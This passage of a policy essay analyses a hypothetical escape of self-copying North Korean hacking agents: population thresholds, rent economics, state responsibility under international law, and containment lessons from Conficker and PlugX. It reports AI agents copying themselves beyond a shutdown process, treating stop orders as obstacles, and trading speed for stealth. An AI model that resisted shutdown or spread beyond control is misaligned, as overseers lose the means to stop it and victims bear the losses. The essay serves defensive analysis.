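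In their own example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a 20% chance of success to hold steady. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the group's size removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. A group of 16 declines, while a group of more than about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no better. The table uses this example with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.10, which give the same 20% requirement.

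| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Growth per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −2.9% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −0.8% |
| 463 | 20.0% | about zero |
| 1,024 | 22.2% | +1.1% |
| 4,096 | 25.9% | +2.9% |

Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

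Because of the threshold, a small test before full release could mislead a unit about whether its agents can spread by themselves. A few dozen might dwindle, while a few hundred more of the same agents might spread. The threshold also means that a recall would not have to stop every agent. If an order to stop left fewer agents than the threshold, the rest would tend to die out, provided that they did depend on cooperation.

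Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and have not fitted it to any real population. They assume that the mix of agents stays the same, that a larger group is no easier to detect, and that machines never become scarce. The last two assumptions favour growth, because defenders would surely be more likely to notice five thousand agents than fifty, and any particular flaw exists on a limited number of machines.

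The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. In one variant, where agents duplicate some of each other's work, it rises from 463 to about 1,714. In another, where agents in a large group hinder each other, the population can grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents, so it would stop growing on its own. If one shared channel limits how much the agents can accomplish together, and the collaboration gain is too low, no number of agents is enough.

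There is very little data to choose between these cases. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results OpenAI had published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the fitted collaboration gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With everything else in the example unchanged, those two values give thresholds of about 1,780 and 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve setting up copies. The model is useful for identifying what to measure, but nobody can yet use it to calculate the threshold for North Korea's agents.

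### Can the agents pay their way?

An agent on a rented machine can continue only if its income covers the rent. Air and colleagues put the price of the single GPU that their 27-billion-parameter model needed at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for thirty days. The two faster GPUs for the larger model cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 for thirty days. An agent that stole $1,000 every thirty days could afford the smaller model at the lowest price but not the highest, and it could not afford the larger model.

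Three hundred agents on the cheaper machines would cost between $7,200 and $14,400 a day, a small sum next to what North Korean hackers already steal. In one quarter, HexagonalRodent, the group that used ChatGPT to write its malware, had access to wallets worth up to $12 million. That is about $133,000 a day, enough to rent several thousand such machines. But the group had people to choose its victims and move the money, and no experiment has shown agents earning a steady income from theft without such people.

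An agent's survival also depends on how much of its takings it keeps. If it sends 80% to the unit's wallets and keeps 20%, it has to steal five times its rent, or $120 to $240 a day on the cheapest machine. A copy that lost the instruction to send money home through a copying error would need only $24 to $48. Such copies would survive more often and could afford more copies of their own. After enough generations, most of the surviving agents might pay Pyongyang nothing, even though no agent had decided to keep the money. This is speculative, but it assumes only that copying errors occur and that agents must pay rent.

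An agent on a hijacked machine can survive without earning anything, because someone else pays for the electricity and hardware. But the owner may notice that the machine is slow or that the bill has gone up, and remove the agent. In the population model, theft therefore raises the loss rate μ. With the invented numbers above, agents that could pay rent and lost 5% of their copies per interval would double in about nine intervals. If using stolen machines raised the losses to 15%, the population would shrink.

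The losses might well be lower than that. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If half of the copies disappeared every ten days, each copy would need to set up another about once every two weeks to keep the numbers level. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade study, so an agent could spend most of the two weeks finding a suitable machine. Companies may detect the agents sooner than ten days, since that figure covers intrusions in general and an agent that keeps a GPU busy all day should be easier to spot than most.

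Agents could also steal access to a model instead of a machine to run it on. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes agents that use stolen credentials to run on commercial AI services. Such an agent has much less data to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents built with the OpenClaw framework consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade study takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. A 50-kilobyte agent could copy itself to almost any computer in an instant, but it would stop working when the provider closed the account, so it would need a steady supply of stolen accounts.

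TechRadar also mentions that a worm on household devices might pay for itself by selling its computing power through a freelancing service. This looks hopeless for Anthropic's TV boxes, since at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, all 15 together would earn about three cents a day. A unit that wanted revenue would have no reason to put agents on such devices, and agents would end up there only because the devices were easy to take over.

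### The sceptical case

Many security specialists doubt that these experiments reveal much about the real internet. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* cites remarks in The Guardian by Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought that even a medium level of monitoring would make the Palisade result look much less frightening. The same objection applies to the Toronto worm and to Anthropic's simulated devices. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) points out that AI alone does not get an agent into a system that has been properly secured and had its flaws fixed.

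O'Reilly also objects that an attacker who sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in is easy to notice. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers, new model software and unusual GPU use are visible in principle. They reply that their agents used several methods of transfer, so defenders have no single pattern to look for, and that companies working with AI move large models all the time. That reply is convincing for an AI company with hundreds of GPUs, but much less so for a hospital or a bank, where a file of that size would stand out.

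Agents could attract less attention by copying themselves more slowly, but then they would need to survive longer on each machine. TechRadar reports that Anthropic regards this trade-off between stealth and speed as an advantage for defenders. Defenders have weeks to react to a population that doubles every few days, if someone recognises early what the agents are.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often have no way to patch cheap connected devices and can only throw them away. A population of agents could survive on neglected machines like these, without getting into well-run banks, if enough of the machines had sufficient computing power. Most currently don't, but that could change as models shrink and household devices get better chips.

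Some critics question how much self-copying matters. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, described the Palisade result as more like "a worm with a planner attached". That description seems right, but the planner is a capability that WannaCry lacked.

Air and colleagues report that AISI has not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. This is reassuring about AI systems that might turn against their developers, but less so about a hacking unit, which would tell its agents to make copies.

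Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the greatest threat at present comes from people who use AI to improve their hacking. He added that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's results. Experts surveyed for *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that the chance of at least one attack in 2026 costing $10 billion or more would roughly triple if AI tools for making worms became widely available. The sample was small and the estimates are very uncertain.

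Chandrasekaran is probably right about the present. North Korean hackers steal billions of dollars with people in charge, and agents have so far survived on their own only in laboratories. But the accident considered here would begin as human misuse. A unit that gave its agents an open-weight model, stolen logins and some cryptocurrency would be supplying much of what agents lack when they start from nothing, and the agents would still have these resources after the unit lost control of them. They could plausibly keep running on them for weeks or months. To last for years, they would have to find new machines faster than they lost old ones, and no experiment has yet tested whether agents can do this while people are trying to remove them.

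## Is the state still responsible for agents it cannot command?

If agents keep stealing after a North Korean unit has lost the means to stop them, North Korea would still be responsible for the thefts on the usual reading of international law. A state answers for what its organs do, a military hacking unit is an organ, and losing control of something dangerous rarely excuses having released it. But lawyers disagree about whether a theft that no officer chose is the state's own act, and governments disagree about which rule it would break. The practical obstacles are larger, because a victim would have to prove where the agents came from and then find a way to make Pyongyang pay compensation.

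The main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of the ILC's Articles as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Articles 1 and 2, a state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian work, this includes wrongful acts involving AI. A victim need not show that the state meant to do harm, unless the obligation itself requires intent.

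### When officers exceed their orders

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau is clearly a state organ, so if its officers release the agents as part of their work, the release is legally an act of North Korea.

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct counts as the state's even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. In the classic case, Mexican officers killed Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French citizen in Mexico, after he could not give them the money they demanded. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it.

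A unit that, without permission, launched agents to steal, whether to meet a quota or to fund itself, would be in much the same position. So if Symantec's Vikram Thakur was right that WannaCry's makers were not serving government objectives, that would change a good deal about how one sees Kim Jong-un's government but probably little about its legal responsibility.

The state's responsibility has limits. An officer who copies the agents onto a private laptop and sells them to a criminal gang may be acting privately. If a front company runs the agents, its conduct may count as the state's only under Article 8, which requires that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. It is then harder to hold the state responsible for acts that went beyond those instructions, because Article 7 applies only to state organs and bodies with governmental authority.

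The text of Article 7 is about people and the bodies they form, so it does not clearly settle the case of an AI agent that ignores an order to stop, as it would for an officer who did the same.

### Is each theft an act of the state?

Suppose the agents rob an exchange, as the unit wanted, and later rob a Chinese bank after the officers have ordered them to stop. Releasing the agents was the unit's act. The bank robbery might be another act of the state, carried out with a tool the unit had set running, or only a consequence of the release.

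The academic debate is mostly about autonomous weapons. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that attribution depends on human conduct with a causal link to the breach. She finds that link in most cases. For an air defence system that fires by itself once switched on, for example, she finds it in the decision to deploy the system and the limits people set for it. But if future AI could develop beyond human control as an independent entity, the link to any human might be "too vague and weak".

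Even then, Boutin suggests that the state might be responsible under Article 8, because the AI itself might count as acting under the state's direction or control, although she dislikes treating machines as independent agents. Agents the state cannot command fall between her air defence system and her imagined future entity. People chose to deploy them and gave them a goal, but may have set few limits, and nobody can switch them off.

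Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, rejects causation as the test for attribution. Roberto Ago, who prepared the ILC's rules on attribution, held that the law attributes an act to a state because of the role in which a person acted, regardless of natural causality. Gaeta therefore treats an autonomous system as only a tool. If people acting for the state deploy it, what it does is attributable to the state, even when nobody intended or could foresee it. She also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy is enough for attribution when an operator has no real chance to intervene, it should also be enough when the operator has no chance at all.

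Other scholars doubt that existing law makes a state responsible for agents it cannot command. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Rohit Gupta, 2024) discusses Jaemin Lee's argument that it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for an AI system's actions when the owner neither knew of nor controlled them. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) cites two scholars who argue that a fully autonomous machine's actions are not attributable to a state that lacks direct and effective control over it.

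Pacholska thinks that, under present law, the commander's decision to deploy is enough to make the state responsible. But she worries that this makes the state's responsibility depend on finding fault with a commander who may have followed every procedure. For the future, she proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, in the legal sense of someone through whom the state acts, and attributing their conduct to the state as if they were one of its organs. Gupta replies that the ILC's rules assume human beings throughout, and that the proposal needs a legal basis beyond its usefulness.

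Gaeta's reading seems the better one for a hacking unit. The opposite view would let a state reduce its responsibility by building in fewer controls, which would be a strange incentive. But her argument is easiest to apply to a military attack, because the laws of war regulate the launch itself. A theft by a copy of a copy, two years after the release and on another continent, is further from anything an officer did, and Gaeta did not write about agents that copy themselves.

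How much depends on the dispute? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents steal $30 million in three stages.

| Theft | Amount | If agents are the state's tools | If only the release is the state's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| From exchanges, before the order to stop | $10 million | Act of the state | Intended consequence |
| From the Chinese bank and others, after the order | $12 million | Act of the state | Consequence, probably foreseeable |
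| By copies that criminals altered to pay themselves | $8 million | Probably the criminals' act, since the tool is now theirs | Consequence, perhaps foreseeable |

If the agents count as tools, North Korea owes $22 million. If only their release counts as its act, each victim has to show that the loss was a close enough consequence of the release. North Korea could then owe as little as $10 million. It could also owe the full $30 million, because losses from other people's crimes can still be consequences of a careless release.

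Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, takes this second approach in an essay of March 2026. He argues that a state that deploys AI in a cyber operation without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should answer for the harm the AI's predictable behaviour causes. His example is Stuxnet, whose spread beyond its intended environment was a foreseeable risk of that kind of program. He would apply the same reasoning where an adversary exploits a well-known weakness in an AI system, and thinks that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might relieve the state of responsibility. Strangers have already altered copies of WannaCry, so a unit could hardly call it unprecedented if they changed its agents.

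Marques's test helps victims of a careless unit. It would help less if the unit had tested its agents well and still lost control of them, and in that case Gaeta's approach helps victims more.

### Which rule would the agents break?

A state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. The existing rules do not cover hacking for money very well.

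The most obvious rule is respect for sovereignty. France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, hold that a cyber operation with damaging effects on another state's territory can violate that state's sovereignty. An operation in which agents took over and disabled computers in a Dutch hospital would probably meet that test. Theft from a private wallet that damaged no computer is less certain to meet it, because governments that accept the rule differ on how serious the effects have to be.

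Britain's attorney general said in 2018, a year after WannaCry disrupted English hospitals, that Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace. The United States has expressed similar doubts but has not gone as far. China insists on sovereignty in cyberspace, so if a Chinese bank were robbed, Beijing could invoke a rule that Britain does not recognize.

Britain relies instead on the rule against intervention, which nearly every state accepts. The rule prohibits coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. In 2022 Britain's attorney general said that interfering with essential medical services might qualify. Another attack like WannaCry might therefore breach the rule as Britain interprets it, at least if coercion doesn't require an intent to influence the government's decisions. Agents that seek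 money are not trying to influence a government, and stealing a company's cryptocurrency does not coerce one.

The duty of due diligence best fits an accidental loss of control. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory or from activities under its control. A victim would have to show that North Korea failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing before release that the agents could be recalled, or giving them an expiry date. It would not have to show that each theft was an act of North Korea.

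It is also the most disputed of the three in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and several others treat it as binding there, while the United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced that it is. UN members have agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm.

Verfassungsblog lists further weaknesses. What counts as reasonable depends on a state's capacities and on current scientific knowledge, so a government could argue that it did its best or that nobody can predict what such systems will do. The rules on transboundary harm also mostly concern physical consequences, such as pollution, rather than financial losses.

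It's also unclear how long the duty would bind North Korea, since the agents would mostly run on machines in other countries, outside its control. The sensible answer is that the duty applies when the unit releases the agents, while it still has control, and afterwards continues to require whatever the unit can still do. The countries where the copies run may have their own duty once they know about the copies.

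The prohibition on the use of force would matter only in the worst cases. According to Marques, Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge a cyber operation mainly by its consequences. Shutting down a power grid and causing deaths might therefore count as a use of force, whatever the agents were trying to do, but stealing cryptocurrency would not.

### "We lost control" as a defence

A government would be tempted to call the escape an accident. Article 23 provides a defence for some accidents, known as force majeure. It requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

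The defence fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or together with other causes, or if the state assumed the risk of its happening. Agents released with weak safeguards seem to fall under both exceptions. The unit created the danger when it let copies make further copies, and it accepted the danger if it knew that it had no reliable way to recall them. It was also never impossible for North Korea to respect its neighbours' computers, because it could have kept the agents on its own networks.

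A more careful state might have a defence. According to the ILC's commentary, a state that contributed to the situation may still plead force majeure if it acted in good faith and its contribution did not make the event any less unforeseen. A unit could make this argument if it had signed its orders, given every agent the same final date and tested a full recall, but an unknown fault in rented hardware then corrupted the instructions of a few copies, which spread. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon as force majeure and distinguish it from a failure in design.

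This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent that treats an order to stop as an obstacle to earning money is doing what its training and instructions made likely, which resembles a design failure more than a mechanical fault such as a jammed valve. The tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in which some agents set up copies beyond the reach of a process that was shutting them down, also make it harder to call such behaviour unforeseen. Gaeta doubts that unintended attacks by autonomous weapons could easily meet the conditions of Article 23. A unit that skipped testing because it was short of money would have a weaker case than an army that followed its own procedures.

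Even if a plea of force majeure succeeds, Article 27 requires the state to comply again as soon as it can, and leaves open whether it must compensate for material loss.

### Stopping what no longer obeys

Under Article 30, a state responsible for a wrongful act must end the act if it is still going on and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it won't happen again. Under Article 31, the state must also make full reparation for the injury the act caused.

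Whether North Korea still has a breach to end depends on what counts as the breach. Under Article 14, an act can be over even though its effects continue. If the only breach was releasing the agents, it ended on the day of the release, and North Korea owes money but has nothing to stop. If the agents' thefts are the state's acts, the breach continues as long as the thefts do. If North Korea breached a duty to prevent harm, that breach lasts as long as the harm it should have prevented. In either of the last two cases, North Korea has to do something about the agents, even though it can't recall them.

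Article 30 should probably not be read as demanding the impossible, but a state that can no longer command its agents can still do a good deal. It can hand over their original instructions, identify the model they use, disclose the wallets they pay into, and explain how they verify orders. If it has lost its servers but kept the signing key, someone else could send the order to stop. It can also stop spending the stolen money. A government that refused to do any of this would struggle to argue that it was doing its best.

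Full reparation covers the victims' losses, and also the costs of finding and removing the copies if those costs follow closely enough from the wrongful act. In the invented example of a release that earned $50 million and did $4 billion of harm, reparation would be eighty times the revenue. A careless release looked profitable only on the assumption that the operator would never have to pay reparation.

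### The duty to warn

A warning might help other countries more than money would, because it could reach them while there were still few copies of the agents. The leading case on the duty to warn is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching ships.

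The court based this partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states, and partly on "elementary considerations of humanity". The first ground applies better to agents on North Korean servers than to agents on rented machines in Finland. The second depends less on territory. A state that knows its agents are loose in hospital networks and says nothing is arguably more at fault than Albania, which may not have laid the mines. But nobody has tested this argument in court, and it is much weaker if only money is at risk.

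Cosmos 954 is closer to the case of an object that escapes its operator. This Soviet satellite, powered by a nuclear reactor, went out of control and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in January 1978. Canada complained that Moscow had given it no warning and had answered its questions late and incompletely. It claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

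Canada had the benefit of a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable for damage on the ground from any space object it launches, whether or not anyone was at fault. The Soviet Union's loss of control was therefore no excuse. A victim of escaped agents would have no such treaty to invoke. As Pacholska points out, international law has no general rule that makes states liable for their objects, only special regimes such as the one for space. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability for military AI but says that states would have to adopt new rules.

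Everyone also knew that Cosmos 954 was a Soviet satellite, so Moscow revealed nothing by admitting that it had launched it. Even so, Moscow paid only half of what Canada asked.

### Would North Korea warn anyone?

A useful warning from North Korea would contain details that only the maker of the agents could have, so it would amount to an admission. North Korea has for years denied making WannaCry. A warning would also give other countries evidence for new sanctions and demands for reparation, and it might help investigators find the unit's other wallets. If North Korea stays silent, the agents may die out, or others may blame a criminal gang for them. A unit that has not told its own superiors about the loss of control has even more reason to wait.

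The balance could change if the agents were about to do serious harm in China. Pyongyang might then rather warn Beijing quietly than let Chinese investigators find out for themselves. It could also anonymously leak the means of stopping the agents, perhaps by sending the signing key to a security company. Other governments could make this easier by promising not to treat a prompt warning as a confession, though North Korea would probably not believe them.

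Even operators with less to lose from disclosure can be slow to report a breach. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The comparison is imperfect, because the ILC's rules bind states and OpenAI is a company that can work openly with the authorities. But OpenAI also has lawyers, regulators and customers, which give it many reasons to report quickly that a North Korean hacking unit does not have.

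An operator also has to know what has happened before it can warn anyone. OpenAI was slow to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, and a unit that watches its agents mainly through incoming payments might learn of a break-in from the news. The ruling in Corfu Channel depended on what Albania must have known, and it would be harder to prove such knowledge against a state that keeps no records of its agents. This is another reason to base the complaint on the careless release as well as the silence afterwards.

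### Proving where the agents came from

While agents still report to their maker, investigators can trace the connection to a server and perhaps to the people who pay for it. Agents the state can no longer command may have stopped reporting long ago, leaving only the evidence on victims' machines. Much of that evidence doesn't identify a particular group, since many groups use the same open-weight models, and both Chinese and North Korean hackers have used ARTEX. If the agents rewrite their own tools, even distinctive code may disappear after enough generations.

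Investigators linked WannaCry to Lazarus largely through earlier versions of the malware. For autonomous agents, the equivalent evidence would be the first agents released and the records of the servers they started from. Those records are easiest to get in the first weeks, before hosting companies delete them. A country that first noticed the agents a year later might not know who had made them, even if it understood exactly how they worked.

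Wallets would be better evidence of an agent's origin than code. If a lost agent still pays into an address that also received money from an earlier North Korean theft, the agent probably came from the same people. But anyone can write a known North Korean address into an agent's instructions. A forger would have to give up the stolen money, which a hostile government could afford more easily than a thief. The evidence would be stronger if many early copies used addresses that nobody had published, and if somebody later moved the money the way North Korean launderers usually do.

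The best proof would be the secret key for signing orders, since only the maker, or someone who got it from the maker, could have it. North Korea would be very unlikely to produce the key, and in some versions of the accident has lost it.

The amount of proof needed depends on its purpose. A government can publicly blame another state based on secret intelligence, and the United States and Britain do not accept that the law obliges them to publish it. American prosecutors needed only probable cause to charge Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry. An international court would require more. In Corfu Channel, the judges accepted indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence would have been, but they required it to leave no room for reasonable doubt. They also refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely from their presence in its waters. By the same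 logic, a North Korean internet address in an old log would not be enough.

A court is unlikely to hear the case in any event. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented, and North Korea has not accepted its general jurisdiction.

### What followed WannaCry

Once the United States was confident that North Korea was behind WannaCry, it formally blamed the country at a briefing in December 2017. Tom Bossert conceded there that the administration had little room left to put more pressure on North Korea.

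In September 2018 prosecutors made the complaint against Park public, and the US Treasury sanctioned him and Chosun Expo, the front company he had worked for, on the same day. A year later it sanctioned Lazarus and two related groups. In July 2020 the European Union put Chosun Expo on its first list of sanctions for cyberattacks, partly because of WannaCry. In February 2021 American prosecutors announced a wider indictment of Park and two other North Koreans, but none of the three has stood trial.

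There is no public record of North Korea paying any reparation. The accusing governments don't seem to have made a formal legal claim against it, like the one Canada made against the Soviet Union over the Cosmos 954 satellite. British taxpayers bore the cost of the disruption to the NHS, and sanctions don't compensate the hospitals. Some victims of cryptocurrency theft do get money back, but only when investigators seize the stolen funds and return them.

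The Corfu Channel case suggests that a judgment would not have quickly changed this. In December 1949, the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000. Albania refused, and the two governments settled only in the 1990s, after Albania's communist government fell.

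## Who would be able to contain the agents?

North Korea would have the clearest duty to stop agents that one of its units had released, but almost no means of doing so. Copies of the agents would run on other people's machines and networks and spend money through other people's exchanges. Many of these people work for companies with no legal duty to the victims. Governments can order some of them to act, though mostly within their own borders.

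Containing the agents includes both stopping their spread and removing the copies already running. Outsiders have cut earlier worms off from their makers but have been much less successful at removing the copies. Agents that adapt would be harder both to stop from spreading and to remove.

### Machines, networks and models

If a copy runs on a rented server, the hosting company can usually switch it off under its terms of service, without a court order, but it first has to know which account to shut down. An agent that pays its bills and keeps a graphics processor busy all day looks much like a small AI company. If it loses its account, it can try another host that checks its customers less carefully. Some hosts sell capacity through resellers and never learn who uses it.

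A copy on a hijacked machine is harder to reach, because the owner has to notice it first. The internet provider can warn the owner, cut the connection or redirect traffic bound for a known address. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, used redirection in December 2024, when it found malware called BadBox on up to 30,000 devices, including digital picture frames and media players. It ordered internet providers with more than 100,000 customers to send the malware's traffic to a BSI server. This cut the devices off from the criminals but left the malware on them.

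Few national agencies can give such an order, and many can only warn and advise. Police can seize a server and judges can authorise more intrusive steps, but getting help from another country's police often takes months.

Device makers can close a flaw with an update. This protects machines the agents have not reached, but may do nothing about a copy already on a machine. The makers of off-brand television boxes, which Anthropic's researchers thought agents might use, often issue no updates.

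A company that hosts the agents' model can stop them by closing their accounts, and so can whoever rents out a server that many of them share. Neither can do much about agents that run their own copy of an open-weight model. A download site can remove the model, but these agents already have it.

### Cutting off the money

Agents on rented machines have to pay rent, so freezing their money could stop them without anyone needing access to the machines. The companies best placed to do this are the issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies kept at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can freeze their coins in any wallet. An exchange can freeze only what customers have deposited with it, and nobody can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet.

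North Korean launderers swap stolen coins quickly. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, they moved much of the money through THORChain, a swapping service run by many independent operators with no company in charge. Some operators voted to halt trading in ether, the stolen currency, but others soon reversed the halt.

Freezes caught a small part of the money stolen from Bybit and, in 2026, a much larger share of the money stolen from Binance. They would work less well against agents, which need only small sums. Renting the cheapest suitable machine costs a copy about $24 a day. If three hundred copies each used a new address every day, investigators would have to find 9,000 addresses a month, most holding a day or two of rent.

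Targeting the hosts that accept cryptocurrency without identity papers would probably be more effective. If those hosts turned the agents away, the agents would have to break into machines instead, and owners would discover and remove more of them. In Crawley and Tanaka's population model, a modest increase in losses can turn growth into decline.

Freezing the unit's own wallets would cost Pyongyang money, but it would not stop the agents and might make them harder to count. As long as copies keep paying a known address, investigators can estimate from the payments how many are still running. After a freeze, the unit or the agents themselves might switch to addresses that nobody is watching.

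### Conficker

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 web domains and checked them for instructions. The makers needed to register only one of these domains to send the worm instructions. But the list depended only on the date, so researchers who took the program apart could calculate it in advance and register the domains first.

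Volunteers did the early work of containing the Conficker worm, partly with their own money. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group. It included security firms, universities, the registries that run domains such as .com, and ICANN (the body that coordinates the domain name system). Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's makers. The group relied on no treaty and had no powers of its own. Its main legal basis was the control that registries already had over their domain names, and the registries took part largely by choice.

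The makers responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 domains a day under more than a hundred endings, many of them national ones such as .fr. The coalition had a few weeks to persuade registries worldwide to block these names in advance. Each copy tried only 500 of the day's domains, so if the makers got one domain past the block, about 1% of the copies would find it that day. With one missed domain every day, the makers would have reached half the copies in about 69 days. The blocking therefore had to be nearly complete, and somebody had to keep it up for years.

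Even complete blocking would have left a gap, because the newest copies could pass files directly to one another. In April 2009 the worm's makers used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some machines. After that they seem to have abandoned the worm. Nobody is publicly known to have been convicted of writing it.

The coalition could count the infected machines that contacted its domains but could not make them delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only files that its makers had signed. Owners had to clean their own machines. Estimates in early 2009 ranged from about 9 million to 15 million infected computers. In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected.

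The Delft researchers also compared countries and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Owners removed Conficker even more slowly than they replaced Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that an abandoned worm was not dangerous enough to bother their customers about. The coalition's success in taking the worm away from its makers probably made the remaining infections seem less urgent.

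### PlugX

PlugX is a family of spying tools that Chinese state hackers have used for well over a decade. A version that copied itself through USB drives appeared around 2020. American prosecutors attribute this version to a group called Mustang Panda and allege that the Chinese government paid for its development. The worm's operators later abandoned the internet address from which the copies received commands, but it kept spreading.

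In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia acquired that address from a hosting company for $7. Over the next six months, it recorded connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The number of computers may differ, because several can share an address and a single computer can use several addresses over time.

Unlike Conficker, this worm accepted commands from whoever held the address, and it had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent that command to every copy that made contact, but did not because this would have meant changing other people's computers in 170 countries without permission. Instead, it let each government decide whether to have machines on its territory cleaned.

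Prosecutors in Paris opened a preliminary investigation and estimated that about 3,000 machines in France were infected. The French gendarmerie's cybercrime unit started a clean-up with Sekoia on 18 July 2024, and within hours it had helped about a hundred victims in France and five other European countries. Sekoia later reported that 34 countries had asked for its data and 22 had shown interest in the clean-up, but only ten had carried it out. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses.

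The FBI worked with the French authorities and obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. It relied on Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure, which since 2016 has allowed a single judge to authorise remote access to infected computers in many districts. The FBI first tested the delete command to make sure it did no other damage. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It informed the owners through their internet providers.

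The American and European figures total fewer than 10,000, compared with the 90,000 or more addresses that used to make contact daily. The units differ, so the true share may be higher or lower than a tenth, but the operation probably did not reach most infections. The command could not reach computers that were offline or in countries that did not take part. It also left the worm on USB drives, which could reinfect clean computers. Sekoia had a way to clean drives that were plugged in at the time, but it was more intrusive.

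### What agents would change

The operation against PlugX is about the best case defenders could hope for. The worm used one fixed address, accepted commands from outsiders and could delete itself, and its makers were no longer trying to control it. If North Korea could not command its agents, defenders might again face no competing operators, but they might have none of the other advantages.

| | Conficker | PlugX worm | Uncommanded agents |
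|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies look for orders | Domains that researchers could predict | One fixed address | Possibly nowhere, or places that the agents pick |
| Whose orders they accept | Only the makers' | Those of whoever holds the address | Those of whoever holds the key, or nobody's |
| How outsiders can remove a copy | The owner cleans the machine | Send the delete command | Switch off or wipe the machine |
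| Known remainder | Nearly a million machines after six years | Offline machines, USB drives and countries that did not take part | No case yet |

Blocking addresses works only if the copies need them. If an agent has lost its command channel but kept its goal, defenders can usefully block only its access to money, to other agents or to a model running elsewhere. Agents that communicate with each other may switch to another channel, as OpenAI's did after the company closed several of their routes.

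Deleting copies remotely would also be riskier than it was for the FBI, which could test one command against one program. Agents that rewrite their tools or pass on altered instructions may differ from machine to machine, so a command that works on one copy could fail on the next or damage the owner's files. Some agents might treat the clean-up as a threat to the task and set up copies elsewhere, as several models did in the Shanghai test when a process was shutting down their service.

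In other ways, agents would be easier to find than either worm because they need far more computing power, so a unit's agents on GPU servers might be gone within months. If models ever become small and capable enough to run on neglected household devices, copies that had adapted to those devices would be a much worse problem.

### Reaching machines in another country

If American investigators found forty copies of an agent on servers in Finland, the simplest legal basis for removing them would be Finland's consent, provided the Americans stayed within its terms. Finnish police could also remove the copies themselves. The removal of the PlugX malware in ten countries shows that consent can work, but the first clean-up began ten months after the security company Sekoia took over the address that infected machines contacted for instructions.

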